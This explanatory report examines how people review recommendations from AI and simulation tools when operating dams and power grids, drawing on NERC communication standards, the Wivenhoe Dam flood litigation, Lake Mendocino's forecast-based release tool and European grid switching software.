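A correct order can still be carried out wrongly if someone mishears it. NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* (COM-002-4) sets out a procedure for spoken instructions between two people. For example, a system operator phones a substation and tells a worker to open breaker 412. The worker repeats the instruction, not necessarily word for word, and the operator confirms that it is right. If the worker repeats it wrongly, the operator gives the order again. If the worker doesn't answer, the operator has to try something else.

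Staff must be trained in this before they give or receive such orders, and the organisations that issue the orders must assess at least once a year how well staff follow the procedure. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved the standard in 2015 in *Communications Reliability Standards*. Utilities use the same method for their own switching. SnoPUD's *Communications*, a procedure from a utility in Washington state, also requires the two people to identify themselves before one gives the other a switching order.

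Repeating an order back shows only that the worker heard it correctly. If an AI recommends the wrong breaker and the system operator accepts the recommendation, the worker can still repeat the wrong number accurately, and the operator can confirm it.

COM-002-4 also leaves a gap when software replaces the phone call. If a system operator clicks to accept a recommendation and the command goes straight to the breaker, there is no second person to repeat it back. The standard doesn't require anyone to repeat back a written instruction either. A utility that wants to keep the pause created by repeating an instruction has to build one into its software.

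### What the grid standards leave out

Neither TOP-001-6 nor COM-002-4 mentions AI in its requirements. The most relevant text is the definition of "operating instruction," which NERC proposed along with COM-002-4 in its *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*. An operating instruction is a command from the personnel who operate the grid in real time, and the term excludes discussion of possible options. An AI recommendation is therefore only an option until a system operator issues it as a command, at which point the same rules apply to it as to any other command from that operator.

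The two standards don't set a minimum accuracy for the model or describe how a system operator should check its advice. They require utilities to keep evidence such as logs and voice recordings, which would show what the system operator ordered but perhaps not what the AI had recommended. Recordings of spoken instructions need to be kept for only 90 days. A utility that wants to be able to investigate a bad decision should save the recommendation, the model version and the data the model used.

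NERC's separate cybersecurity standards apply to software in control rooms. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* argues that the drafters of those standards didn't have self-learning systems in mind, and suggests that utilities document, test and approve each change to a model as they would any other system change. HSI is a vendor, but the advice is sound, because if a model retrains itself overnight, the system operator may be relying on a tool that nobody has approved.

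### Wivenhoe Dam, January 2011

The flood at Wivenhoe Dam in Queensland led to an unusually detailed legal examination of how engineers used a manual, computer models and forecasts, though no AI was involved. The dam is on the Brisbane River upstream of Brisbane. Its owner, the public authority Seqwater, uses it to store drinking water and hold back floods. About half of the river's catchment is below the dam, where nobody can control the flow.

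Four flood engineers ran the dam in shifts. Two worked for Seqwater and one for the State of Queensland. The fourth, the senior flood operations engineer, worked for SunWater, a company that Seqwater had contracted to manage floods.

The manual ranked the engineers' objectives. The safety of the dam came first, then protecting urban areas, then limiting disruption to rural life, which mostly meant keeping bridges open. Refilling the water supply and protecting wildlife came last. The engineers had to predict how high the lake would rise and choose a strategy accordingly. The water supply was full when the lake reached 67 metres. The levels below are from the New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021).

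| Strategy | Predicted peak of the lake | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Up to 68.5 metres | Keep rural bridges open |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74 metres | Move from protecting bridges to protecting the city |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 metres, with higher flows downstream | Keep the river below 4,000 cubic metres per second at Moggill, just above the urban area |
| W4 | Above 74 metres | Protect the dam, even if the city floods |

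The engineers declared a flood event on 6 January and opened the gates at 4 p.m. the next day. By 8 a.m. on 8 January, the lake had passed 68.5 metres. But they held releases at about 1,300 cubic metres per second until the evening of 9 January, which kept two bridges open. Then extreme rain fell, and the flow into the lake twice exceeded 10,000 cubic metres per second. By 11 January, they had to make very large releases to protect the dam, and large areas of Brisbane and Ipswich flooded.

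The releases accounted for 39 to 51 percent of the river's peak flow at Moggill, according to the summary of *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (Supreme Court of New South Wales, 2019). But the plaintiff's own modelling put the peak at about 5,400 cubic metres per second even without releases, well above the level at which damage begins.

### The dispute over forecasts

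The owner of a flooded sports shop sued on behalf of almost 7,000 people and businesses. The main complaint was that the engineers had based releases on rain that had already fallen and had effectively ignored forecasts. The plaintiffs argued that releasing more water before the worst rain would have left more room in the lake for it.

The engineers had two kinds of forecast. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology emailed them a 24-hour forecast for the dams' catchments twice a day. It also published forecasts for up to eight days ahead, which combined the results of several countries' weather services. The longer forecasts allowed more time to act but were less certain about where the rain would fall. Location mattered because rain above a dam fills its lake, while rain below it leaves less room in the river for water released from the dam. None of the forecasts gave probabilities.

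The trial judge found all three defendants liable in 2019. He held that the manual required the engineers to use forecasts when choosing a strategy and that they had failed to do so. The Supreme Court of New South Wales described their errors as systemic failures to apply a manual they had drafted, rather than reasonable mistakes made in the heat of the moment. It later apportioned half the liability to Seqwater, 30 percent to SunWater and 20 percent to the State.

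In 2021, the New South Wales Court of Appeal overturned the finding against Seqwater. SunWater and the State had already settled. The appeal judges agreed with the trial judge that the engineers had to take forecast rain into account, but rejected his view that the manual required them to predict the lake's peak as if the dam would release no water.

A rough calculation from the court's figures shows how much this mattered. On the morning of 9 January, the lake's flood space held about 180,000 megalitres (a megalitre is a million litres). One engineer estimated from forecasts that 500,000 to 1,000,000 megalitres might flow in over the next three days. With the higher figure and no releases, the flood space would hold 1,180,000 megalitres, more than the 910,000 it holds when the lake is at 74 metres, so strategy W4 would apply.

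But the dam was releasing about 1,300 cubic metres per second, or roughly 337,000 megalitres in three days. Subtracting that leaves 843,000 megalitres, so the lake would stay below 74 metres and protecting the city would remain the priority. The same forecast leads to a different strategy depending on the assumed releases, which might not appear on the screen. Anyone reviewing an AI prediction of a lake's level should find out what releases it assumes.

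Seqwater also won because of a Queensland law that makes public authorities harder to sue. The plaintiff had to show that the engineers' conduct was so unreasonable that no authority in Seqwater's position could properly have considered it reasonable. The appeal judges found no evidence of that. They gave weight to the fact that four experienced engineers had agreed on what to do, and that Seqwater's two had followed a strategy set by the senior engineer. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in April 2022, ending the case against Seqwater, as InDaily Queensland's *Dam devastation* (2022) reported.

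### Following or departing from a model

The Court of Appeal judged the engineers by what they did, given what they knew or should have known. They had to take forecasts into account and use professional judgment about how much weight to give them. Departing from the manual didn't automatically make them negligent. On that approach, "the model recommended it" would not be a complete defence for an operator who follows bad AI advice. Operators also could not safely ignore a forecast that the manual requires them to consider.

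Anyone who departs from a recommendation should write down their reasons at the time. Years later, the engineers accepted that, at least to some extent, they couldn't remember their reasoning beyond what was in their situation reports and saved model runs. The trial judge rejected much of their evidence as self-justifying reconstruction.

The manual allowed the senior engineer to depart from its procedures after trying to consult Seqwater's chairperson and the head of a state department. This process would have been far quicker than a major deviation at the Corps. The engineers considered using it at one stage, but nobody took the required steps.

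Following a senior colleague can still be legally risky after the appeal. The result depended on a law for public authorities, and a private power company would probably face the ordinary test of reasonable care. It also depended on the fact that no witness at the trial had addressed the stricter test. Agreement among four engineers may help in court, but it doesn't show that any of them checked the others' work.

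The split between employers also affected who had to answer for the decisions. Seqwater owned the dam, but on appeal it could be liable only for its own two engineers, not for the senior engineer who set the strategy. A utility that hires an outside firm to run an AI model could face a similar dispute. The contract should specify who answers for a wrong forecast and who answers for acting on it.

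### Assigning the roles for one release

In the earlier example, a model recommends on Monday that a dam start releasing water at 6 a.m. on Wednesday. If the manual gives the water manager discretion to release on a forecast within a set band of storage, the utility could assign the roles as follows.

| Role | Person | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares | Forecasting engineer | Checks the input data, runs the model and saves its output. Doesn't decide on releases. |
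| Recommends | Duty engineer | Compares the output with other information and signs a recommendation, which may differ from the AI's. |
| Approves | Water manager | Accepts, changes or rejects a release within the manual. Refers anything outside it to the division. |
| Executes | Dam operator | Repeats the order back, moves the gates and reports the new flow. |
| Can stop it | Dam operator, duty engineer or water manager | Can halt the gates if there is immediate danger. Only the water manager can order a different release. |
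| Takes over | Named deputy, then a named official at the division | Has the water manager's full authority from a time recorded in the log. |

The power to stop needs limits because stopping can also be dangerous. If the operator sees people in the river channel, holding the gates in place gives them time to get out. Closing the gates completely might leave the lake too full for the storm, so the water manager makes that decision.

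The utility also needs to set a time when the deputy takes over. The steps that follow the analysis take 13 hours in this example, so someone with authority must have the recommendation by 5 p.m. on Tuesday. The duty engineer could call the deputy if the water manager hasn't answered within an hour, and the division an hour after that.

If the recommendation hasn't reached anyone with authority by 5 p.m. on Tuesday, the early release doesn't go ahead, and operators follow the manual's rules for observed water levels. Silence should never count as approval of the AI's recommendation. The Wivenhoe manual also covered a complete loss of communications, with a table matching each lake level to a gate setting. The table started with a small opening of one gate at 67.5 metres and ended with all five gates fully open at 75.3 metres. An operator alone at the dam could follow it without a forecast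 or a phone line.

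## Reviewing a recommended reservoir release

At Lake Mendocino in northern California, software recommends how much water to release before a storm. The National Weather Service forecasts the flow into the lake. Sonoma Water, the local water agency, feeds that forecast into a tool called Ensemble Forecast Operations and sends a recommendation to the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose water manager can accept, change or reject it.

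The tool is a risk-based simulation, not a learned model. It calculates what the lake would do under many possible inflows, using arithmetic that an engineer can check. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multipurpose Reservoir* (Delaney, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and reports a test on 26 years of weather. The case is useful here because a reviewer would have nearly the same job if a learned model supplied the inflow forecast.

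### The old rule and the new manual

Lake Mendocino lies behind Coyote Valley Dam, near the head of the Russian River. In winter, storage up to 68,400 acre-feet is for water supply, and the space above that is for floods (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). At 116,500 acre-feet, the lake reaches a spillway with no gates, so operators cannot control the flow over it.

For decades, the Corps had to empty the flood space as soon as the river downstream could take the water, whatever the forecast. Eos' *Weather and watershed forecasting make for dam smart water use* describes how the Corps followed this policy in December 2012, releasing water after a heavy storm raised the lake. No more storms came that winter, and California was entering a drought that lasted several years.

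Under the manual revised in October 2025, the water manager can keep up to 11,650 acre-feet in the flood space, which raises the winter limit to 80,050 acre-feet. The dam dates from 1959, and the Corps had updated the dam's manual in 1986 and 2011 without changing the flood schedules, according to Sonoma Water's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025).

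An operator who keeps that extra water has to be able to release it before a flood. The Corps' July 2026 presentation on its work with CW3E gives two days for the release and one to three more for the water to travel 74 miles and pass Guerneville, a flood-prone town. The forecast therefore has to be reliable three to five days ahead. Releasing 11,650 acre-feet in two days requires an average flow of about 2,940 cubic feet per second (cfs), plus any inflow to the lake.

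The manual ties the water manager's discretion to a particular forecast. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' notice for the draft, *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025), names the Weather Service's five-day deterministic forecast, which gives a single predicted flow for each time. A letter from the Western States Water Council (2025) congratulating the agencies also cites five-day Weather Service forecasts as the basis of the finished manual. Sonoma Water's tool instead uses an ensemble forecast, a set of equally plausible forecasts whose spread shows the uncertainty, so it can recommend a different release than the deterministic forecast would support.

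### From forecast to recommendation

Before Sonoma Water receives a forecast, a forecaster at the California-Nevada River Forecast Center (CNRFC), the Weather Service office for these rivers, compares the river model with the gauges. The forecaster may correct a suspect reading or adjust the model's estimate of current conditions, repeating this until the forecast looks credible. But the forecaster works on a single forecast, and software generates the ensemble afterwards. When Delaney and colleagues described the process, CNRFC staff did not tune their work to the ensemble, so they had checked its starting point but not its spread.

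In winter and spring, Sonoma Water runs its tool at least once a day, and more often during large storms, and shares the results with the Corps. It publishes one forecast, from 17 February 2026, as an example. Its chart shows storage in Lake Mendocino and nearby Lake Sonoma, and flows in the river below them, across the range of possible forecasts.

The weather that week shows why the decision is hard. No meaningful rain had fallen in California since 6 January, according to CNRFC's *Water Resources Update* (2026) of 12 February, but forecasters expected the next week's storms to double the Sierra Nevada snowpack. After five dry weeks, any extra water in a reservoir is valuable, but a run of storms is the main reason to release it.

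Sonoma Water's staff use the chart to write a recommendation for the Corps to consider. Sonoma Water is responsible for supply and benefits most from holding water, but the person who decides works for the Corps, which is responsible for managing floods.

### How the tool calculates a release

The calculation keeps a running account of the lake for each member of the ensemble:

storage tomorrow = storage today + inflow − release − losses

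The tool then works through these steps.

1. It simulates storage for every member, day by day for 15 days, with no flood release. The published tests used 61 members.
2. For each day, it counts the share of members in which storage passes a critical level. If 12 of 61 pass it on day 6, the forecast risk for day 6 is about 20 percent.
3. It compares that share with the risk that the agencies tolerate for that day.
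4. Where the share is too high, it finds the release that would bring enough members back to the critical level. This release has to respect the limits of the gates and must not push the river above 8,000 cfs at Hopland, where minor flooding begins.
5. Different days can call for different releases. The tool takes the one with the largest release on the first day.
6. The next day, it starts again with a new forecast.

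If the risk is within tolerance on all 15 days, the tool releases only what water users and fish downstream need.

The critical level in the tests was 111,000 acre-feet, well above the manual's winter limit. Jasperse (2022) lists the tool among the options for the new manual and says it operates without a traditional rule curve. The Corps chose a more cautious approach that sets a fixed ceiling on the extra water in winter.

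Most of the judgement in the tool is in the tolerated risk. Delaney and colleagues chose it by simulating more than a thousand candidate curves, each of which set a tolerance for every day from 1 to 15. They scored each curve as follows:

J = (S + Q) × NoSpill

S and Q each run from 0 to 1. S rises with the water stored on 10 May, the end of the flood season, and Q rises as the volume of floodwater at Hopland falls. NoSpill is 1 if the lake never reached the spillway and 0 if it did, so a single spill makes the whole score 0.

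The researchers chose curves using 16 of the years and tested them on the other 10, in five different splits. In one split, the 16 years did not include the flood of February 1986, the largest in the record. The best curve for those years scored 1.69, as high as the best in any other split. In the other 10 years, the 1986 flood sent water over the spillway and the curve's score fell to 0. A learned model can fail in the same way, so a reviewer should ask which floods its developers used and which they held back.

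With the final curve, the simulated lake held a median of 33 percent more water on 10 May than under the old rule, and the frequency of flooding downstream did not change markedly. *Ensemble Flow Forecasts for Risk Based Reservoir Operations of Lake Mendocino*, an earlier account of the work by Delaney, Mendoza and colleagues, describes a simulation of February 1986. The tool stored water while forecasts were dry, then released water for seven days before the storm and nearly closed the gates during it. The lake stayed below the spillway, but overtopped it when the old rule was simulated.

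### A worked example

Suppose the lake holds 79,000 acre-feet on a winter morning and a storm is due on days 4 and 5. The forecast ensemble, invented for this example, has ten members. The critical level is the manual's winter limit of 80,050 acre-feet. The table shows storage in acre-feet if the Corps makes no flood release.

| Member | End of day 3 | End of day 4 | End of day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
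| A | 79,100 | 79,300 | 79,500 |
| B | 79,100 | 79,500 | 79,900 |
| C | 79,200 | 79,700 | 80,600 |
| D | 79,200 | 79,900 | 81,500 |
| E | 79,200 | 80,000 | 82,400 |
| F | 79,300 | 80,700 | 83,500 |
| G | 79,300 | 81,600 | 84,800 |
| H | 79,400 | 82,900 | 86,050 |
| I | 79,500 | 84,450 | 89,300 |
| J | 79,700 | 87,000 | 94,000 |
| **Share above 80,050** | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| **Tolerated risk** | 10% | 10% | 20% |

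On day 4, the tolerance allows one member in ten to stay above the limit. Member J can stay there, but member I has to come down from 84,450 to 80,050, which takes a release of 4,400 acre-feet. On day 5, two members can stay above the limit, so the release has to bring member H down from 86,050 to 80,050, which takes 6,000 acre-feet.

During the storm, streams that join the river below the dam may by themselves raise it to the limit at Hopland. The release therefore has to fit into the first three days. Meeting the day 4 target requires releasing about 1,470 acre-feet a day, and meeting the day 5 target requires 2,000. The tool uses the larger figure and recommends a release of about 1,000 cfs.

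The five-day single forecast could lead to a smaller release. If it puts storage at 82,950 acre-feet at the end of day 5, near the middle of the ensemble, the Corps would need to release only 2,900 acre-feet to get back to the limit. The water manager has to decide how much weight to give the wetter ensemble members, knowing that the manual refers to the single forecast.

A reviewer should also catch a timing problem. Water that leaves the dam on day 3 reaches Guerneville on days 4 to 6, when the storm may already be flooding the town. The recommendation stays within the limit at Hopland but doesn't account for the river further downstream. The early version of the real tool had the same weakness. It simulated only the upper river, and Delaney and colleagues warned that its releases might raise the flood risk below that stretch.

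The water manager could instead release 3,000 acre-feet a day on days 1 and 2, at about 1,500 cfs. The last of that water would pass Guerneville between days 3 and 5, which would reduce the overlap with the storm but may not remove it.

Neither mistake would be a disaster in this example. If the Corps releases the 6,000 acre-feet and the storm misses, the lake stands at about 73,000 acre-feet, still 4,600 above the old winter limit. If the Corps releases nothing and member J comes true, the lake reaches 94,000 acre-feet, which is 22,500 below the spillway. A second storm would then be the danger, because the Corps would have to release almost 14,000 acre-feet to get back to the limit.

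### What the reviewer checks

The reviewer can start by comparing the gauged inflow and lake level with yesterday's forecast for today. A gap may mean a faulty sensor or a model that started from the wrong conditions. Some of Lake Mendocino's water is imported from the Eel River through a hydroelectric project, and those imports fell in 2006 and again in 2021 and 2023. Delaney and colleagues had to replace the older import figures in their simulation because those figures no longer described the system. A model trained on the old record without that correction would predict more imported water than now arrives.

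The condition of the ground affects how much rain reaches the reservoir. Dry soil absorbs some rain that would run off wet soil, and at higher elevations some precipitation falls as snow and stays there. Eos reports that Eric Shearer of the Corps and Christine Albano of the Desert Research Institute compared how 42 reservoirs in four western states responded to storms of equal strength over 40 years. The share of rain that ran off varied less from storm to storm in small, low basins in Southern California than in higher basins of the Sierra Nevada. Where that share varies a lot, the inflow forecast can be wrong even when the rain forecast is accurate.

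Shearer and Albano also studied the lag between rain and inflow. If a storm is two days away and its water takes another two days to reach the lake, the water manager has four days to decide.

When forecasts differ, the reviewer needs to know what they differ on. On 13 February 2026, about 70 percent of the members in CW3E's weather ensemble showed at least a weak atmospheric river, a long band of moist air, over San Diego County. CW3E's *Winter Storm Update* (2026) noted considerable uncertainty about its peak strength. Most members showed moisture arriving but differed on the amount, which determines the release. Similar river forecasts can also mislead the reviewer if they start from the same weather model.

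The whole ensemble may also be biased. Delaney and colleagues compared past ensembles with the inflows that followed and found that forecasts from December to March were systematically too low, especially one to six days ahead. For large inflows, most forecasts came within about 20 percent of the actual inflow but still tended to be low. In the worked example, if every member gains 10 percent too little water, H needs a release of 6,705 acre-feet instead of 6,000. Their test used a weather model from 2012, so a reviewer today needs newer figures, but the same simple comparison can be made for any forecast.

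Downstream flow is hard to predict even when the weather is known. Delaney and colleagues ran their river model on the flood of New Year's Day 2006 using observed weather. The model underestimated the peak at Hopland (18,600 cfs against an actual 24,100) and overestimated it further downstream at Healdsburg (65,400 cfs against an actual 56,000). A reviewer who sees a forecast of 7,500 cfs at Hopland shouldn't assume there is room for another 500.

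The flood schedule in the tests allowed a maximum release of 4,000 cfs when the lake held between 68,400 and 98,700 acre-feet. Operators also have to change the flow gradually, because a sudden drop can strand young salmon on gravel bars. A recommended release may therefore be legal as a daily average but impossible to reach by the assumed hour.

Finally, the reviewer considers whether the release can wait for the next forecast. In the example, releasing 6,000 acre-feet over days 1 and 2 requires a flow of about 1,500 cfs. Releasing it all on day 2 requires about 3,000 cfs, which is still under the maximum. Water released on day 3 or later will reach Guerneville during or just after the storm. The water manager can therefore wait one day for a better forecast but not two, and could start with a small release on day 1 and decide on the rest after the next forecast.

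### Storage since the change

CW3E counts about 54,500 acre-feet of additional water at Lake Mendocino between 2017 and March 2026, most of it from temporary deviations before the new manual. The most valuable gain may have come in February 2020, when the Corps held back an extra 11,000 acre-feet. Sonoma Water believes this probably kept the lake from going dry in October 2021.

Sonoma Water reports that storage rose by 20 percent in the first winter under the new manual. Donald Seymour, the agency's deputy chief engineer, said in The Ukiah Daily Journal's *Less rain, more storage* (2026) that the lake held 84,000 acre-feet in April 2026 and would have held less than 68,000 without the new rules. (The permitted level rises in spring, so the April storage did not break the winter limit.) These figures come from the agencies that run the programme, and they compare the lake's actual storage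 with an estimate of what the old rule would have left.

Storing extra water in spring doesn't guarantee a full lake in autumn. In November 2026, the Army Corps closed both boat ramps at Lake Mendocino because the water had dropped too far, and the lake was more than 7 feet lower than a year earlier, according to The Mendocino Voice's *Army Corps closes both Lake Mendocino boat ramps as water drops* (2026).

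The Corps has used forecasts to release water as well as to keep it. In the 2025 water year, which runs from October to September, it emptied flood space five times because of a forecast. Sonoma Water reports no increase in downstream flooding over the seven years of trials. This is encouraging, but seven years is a short time to judge flood safety. The dam's designers expected the lake to reach the spillway in a flood with a 1-in-50 chance each year, and the chance of at least one such flood in seven years is about 13 percent.

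Storage figures can't show how often the water manager changed a recommendation or whether the changes helped. To find out, the Corps and Sonoma Water would need to save each recommendation with the decision that followed and the actual inflow. They could then calculate a catch rate and a false rejection rate, which is the share of good recommendations that the water manager rejected or made worse.

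### Putting a learned forecast into the same review

A learned model could supply the inflows in step 1 without changing the rest of the calculation. The reviewer would still compare the forecast with the gauges, the ground, the river and the gates, but some parts of the job would become harder.

The counting in step 2 needs an ensemble, but some learned models produce only one forecast. *AIFL*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, describes one of these, a model for rivers worldwide. Its developers plan to add probabilistic output. A utility could run such a model once for each of many weather forecasts. The spread of the results would reflect uncertainty about the weather but not about how the model turns rain into river flow, so it would probably be too narrow.

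The agencies would also have to choose the tolerated risk again, because Delaney and colleagues fitted their curve to forecasts that tended to be too low. If a learned model's forecasts tended to be too high, operators following the same curve would release more water than necessary.

Learned models would also be harder to correct by hand. A CNRFC forecaster who thinks the soil is wetter than the river model assumes can change that estimate. The internal state of most learned models is a set of numbers without labels such as "soil moisture", so a forecaster may be able to change only the final answer.

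Because the manual ties the extra storage to Weather Service forecasts, the water manager could consult a forecast from a vendor's machine-learning model but couldn't use it in place of the official forecast as the basis for holding water.

### Learned models against official river forecasts

Whether a utility should want a learned forecast depends partly on how it compares with the forecasts people already produce. In *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting*, Tran, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested learned models against the forecasts CNRFC issued. Most earlier studies had used an easier baseline, such as a simulation of past flows with no forecaster involved. The comparison covered 50 locations in California and Nevada from 2012 to 2022, with forecasts from 1 to 96 hours ahead.

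The official forecasts were better overall at both predicting flow and warning of floods. According to Eos, the learned models could do better at very short lead times, but their accuracy declined quickly as lead time grew.

The learned models did worse than CNRFC even when the researchers gave them the actual weather, while CNRFC used biased weather forecasts. Poor rain forecasts therefore can't explain the difference. The learned models may have been worse at predicting river flow from rain, or lacked information that CNRFC's forecasters had, such as a planned release from a dam upstream.

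Tran and colleagues compared whole systems, so their study can't establish that the forecasters' expertise explains CNRFC's advantage or is irreplaceable, as they claim. CNRFC also uses a different kind of river model, and either the model or the forecasters could account for the advantage. Measuring the forecasters' contribution would require comparing forecasts from the same river model before and after a forecaster adjusted them. The study also didn't give forecasters a learned model's output to correct, so it provides no evidence of how well people catch such a model's errors.

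The result is still a good reason to base decisions at Lake Mendocino mainly on the official forecast. The study covered the office that serves the lake, and its longest lead time of four days falls within the three to five days the Corps needs. But the data end in 2022, and learned models have changed a great deal since then.

Another group found almost the opposite pattern. *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* compares a learned model called FHNN with official Weather Service flood forecasts, which people also made with the help of a physics-based model. The official forecasts were more accurate for the first 18 hours after they were issued, and FHNN was significantly better after that.

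*Hierarchically Disentangled Recurrent Network for Factorizing System Dynamics of Multi-scale Systems* (Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) explains how FHNN works. One part of the network uses past weather and river flow to infer the state of the catchment on three time scales. The fast one can represent runoff from a downpour, and the slow one snow or groundwater that takes months to reach the river. A second part combines this state with the weather forecast to predict the flow. When new gauge readings arrive, the first part updates the state automatically, which is roughly what a CNRFC forecaster does by hand.

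Ghosh and colleagues tested FHNN on river basins served by the Weather Service's North Central office. It did especially well in cold catchments and in those where little of the rain reaches the river. Ground and snow conditions change slowly there, so a model that tracks them well has an advantage for days. Floods on the Russian River come almost entirely from atmospheric rivers, which arrive fast. This difference could explain why the two comparisons disagree, though the groups also used different models and official forecasts.

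Learned models are least reliable for rare floods. One remedy that Ghosh and colleagues propose is to train FHNN first on the output of a physics-based model, which can simulate conditions that no gauge has recorded.

Global comparisons don't yet settle the question either. ECMWF's developers have not yet systematically compared AIFL with the centre's existing flood system. Google uses its machine-learning flood model to issue forecasts in more than 80 countries, but the evidence for the model's accuracy depends heavily on subjective choices in the evaluation.

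A utility considering a learned forecast should therefore run its own comparison, on its own river and at the lead time its decisions need. It should report results for the largest floods separately, because ordinary days dominate any average.

### Operators' habits

Water managers bring their own experience to a recommendation, and they can give recent events too much weight. Gautam, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Homo Juridicus, Homo Heuristicus, and Homo Anticipans*, built a simulation inspired by Lake Mendocino to explore this. Some simulated operators followed the written rules strictly, some relied on rules of thumb from experience, and some acted on forecasts. A rule of thumb in which operators guard against a repeat of severe past events best matched the lake's real history.

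In the simulation, this habit gradually made the area more vulnerable to floods. Drought is the more common extreme at Lake Mendocino, so the operators adapted to it over time by keeping more water. Acting on forecasts as well may offset this added risk. The researchers inferred the habit from water levels, without observing people making decisions, so other habits might fit the record equally well.

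There is some independent evidence that operators used discretion. Delaney and colleagues simulated the lake from 2000 to 2010, and the real lake peaked higher than the simulated one in six of those years. They attribute this to operators letting water stay in the flood space, years before any manual allowed for forecasts.

During review, a habit can look like good judgement. A water manager who remembers the wasted release of December 2012 may reject a sound recommendation to release water before a storm, and one who has just been through a flood may reject a sound recommendation to hold it. The Corps could look for this habit by checking whether managers reject more recommendations to release water after a dry year and more recommendations to hold it after a wet one.

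The tool also reflects the operators' preferences. They told its designers that they strongly disliked releases over the spillway, so the designers gave a score of zero to any curve that causes a spill. The rule makes sense because nobody can control a spill, but it also rejects a curve that would spill slightly in one extreme flood and save a large amount of water in every other year. A reviewer who shares the operators' dislike of spills is unlikely to question the rule.

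## Reviewing a recommended action on the power grid

A grid operator often has less than an hour to choose a remedial action, a change that brings the grid back within its limits, whereas a water manager may have days to plan a release. Switching lines reroutes power at almost no cost, but redispatch, in which the operator pays some power stations to produce less and others to produce more, is expensive. Managing congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024 (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026, *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*). Several European operators are therefore testing software that searches for switching plans.

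### A forecast overload

In this invented example, four lines carry power from a substation near several wind farms to a city. At 3 p.m., the forecast for 6 p.m. shows 1,000 megawatts (MW) flowing to the city. The lines are electrically identical, so each would carry 250 MW. Lines B, C and D can carry 480 MW each, but line A is older and can carry only 240, so it would overload.

An AI proposes three remedial actions:

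1. Open line A, so that the other three lines carry everything.
2. Redispatch 300 MW, so that the wind farms produce less and power stations near the city produce more.
3. Split the northern substation, so that one 200 MW wind farm feeds line A alone and the other generators feed B, C and D.

Software simulates each recommended action with every line working, then runs a contingency analysis in which each line fails in turn. Engineers call a grid that passes this analysis "N-1 secure".

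| Action | Line A | Lines B, C and D | Highest loading after one line fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 MW (104%) | 250 MW each (52%) | 139%, on A |
| Open line A | Off | 333 MW each (69%) | **104%, on two of B, C and D** |
| Redispatch 300 MW | 175 MW (73%) | 175 MW each (36%) | 97%, on A |
| Split the substation | 200 MW (83%) | 267 MW each (56%) | 83% |

The contingency analysis rules out opening line A because, if line B then failed, lines C and D would carry 500 MW each, which is over their limit. Opening A looks best only while the other lines all work, when no line is loaded above 69 percent and the switching costs almost nothing.

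Redispatch passes but costs the most. Splitting the substation also passes and is nearly free, but a fault on line A would then cut off the 200 MW wind farm. The operator would have to confirm that reserves elsewhere could replace the wind farm's output.

Opening line A and also redispatching 50 MW would be better than any plan on the list. The remaining lines would carry 317 MW each, and 475 MW each (99 percent) after one of them fails. This plan needs a sixth of the redispatch in the AI's second proposal. An operator can find it only if the software lets people simulate their own ideas, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) recommends. The operator could also wait for a newer wind forecast, as long as enough time remains to carry out a plan before 6 p.m.

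### What the simulation can miss

A simulation reliably catches a violated limit if its inputs are right. If the operator chooses the combined plan and the wind farms then produce 100 MW more than forecast, a line failure would leave the other two lines carrying 525 MW each, or 109 percent of their limit. The plan's 1 percent margin is too small to cover an ordinary forecast error, so the operator should also simulate the plan with more wind.

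An outage missing from the model is more dangerous. Suppose line D is out for maintenance and nobody has entered the outage. The screen still shows a secure plan, but opening line A would leave only B and C, with 475 MW on each. If either then failed, the other would have to carry 950 MW, almost twice its limit. The operator can catch the error by comparing the model's present flows with the meters, since the meter on D would read zero.

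The software also simulates only the failures on its list. If lines B and C hang from the same towers, one storm could bring down both. An analysis that removes one line at a time would not show the effect of losing both.

Line loading is only one of the limits that matter. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* that a plan can pass their contingency check and still have problems with voltage, stability or protection equipment. Their check uses a fast approximation called DC load flow, which leaves out voltage. A full AC calculation includes voltage but takes far longer.

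Westerbeck and colleagues' software uses the fast calculation to search for plans and the full one to test the most promising. On one of their two test grids, only 16.9 percent of the plans from the fast search passed. About a quarter failed because the full calculation showed no improvement or even a worse overload. For many others, the full calculation found no solution, which can mean a voltage collapse or merely bad data. A reviewer should therefore know which calculation produced the figures on the screen.

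### Switching tools in European control rooms

Westerbeck and colleagues designed their tool to fit the time operators have. In the day-ahead process, German operators spend about 45 minutes working out switching plans by hand, and Belgian operators aim for less than 30. The tool has to finish within 15 minutes so that people can review its plans and run the short-circuit and stability studies it omits. Planners at two European transmission operators are now evaluating it.

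The tool is a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to many plans and keeps the better ones. Its output raises the same problems for a reviewer as a learned model's would. On one test grid, the best plan cut the total overload from 2,637 to 905 MW by disconnecting two lines and splitting two substations. Another plan only disconnected two lines and reached 918 MW. The 13 MW difference barely exceeds a typical forecast error, so the researchers expect operators to prefer the simpler plan. Ranking by a single score would have put the more complicated plan first.

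On the other grid, every action failed the full check on its own, but some combinations cut the overload from 1,269 MW to about 160 MW. An operator who judged each step separately would reject a good plan. The operator still needs to look at the steps, because the grid may be worse off halfway through the switching than before it began.

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses a tool called GridOptions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* counts it among the first AI-based decision-support tools in a grid control room, though it relies on search and simulation instead of a learned model. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch grid with many new solar parks. Operators use it in the evening, when they check whether the grid will be secure the next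 day.

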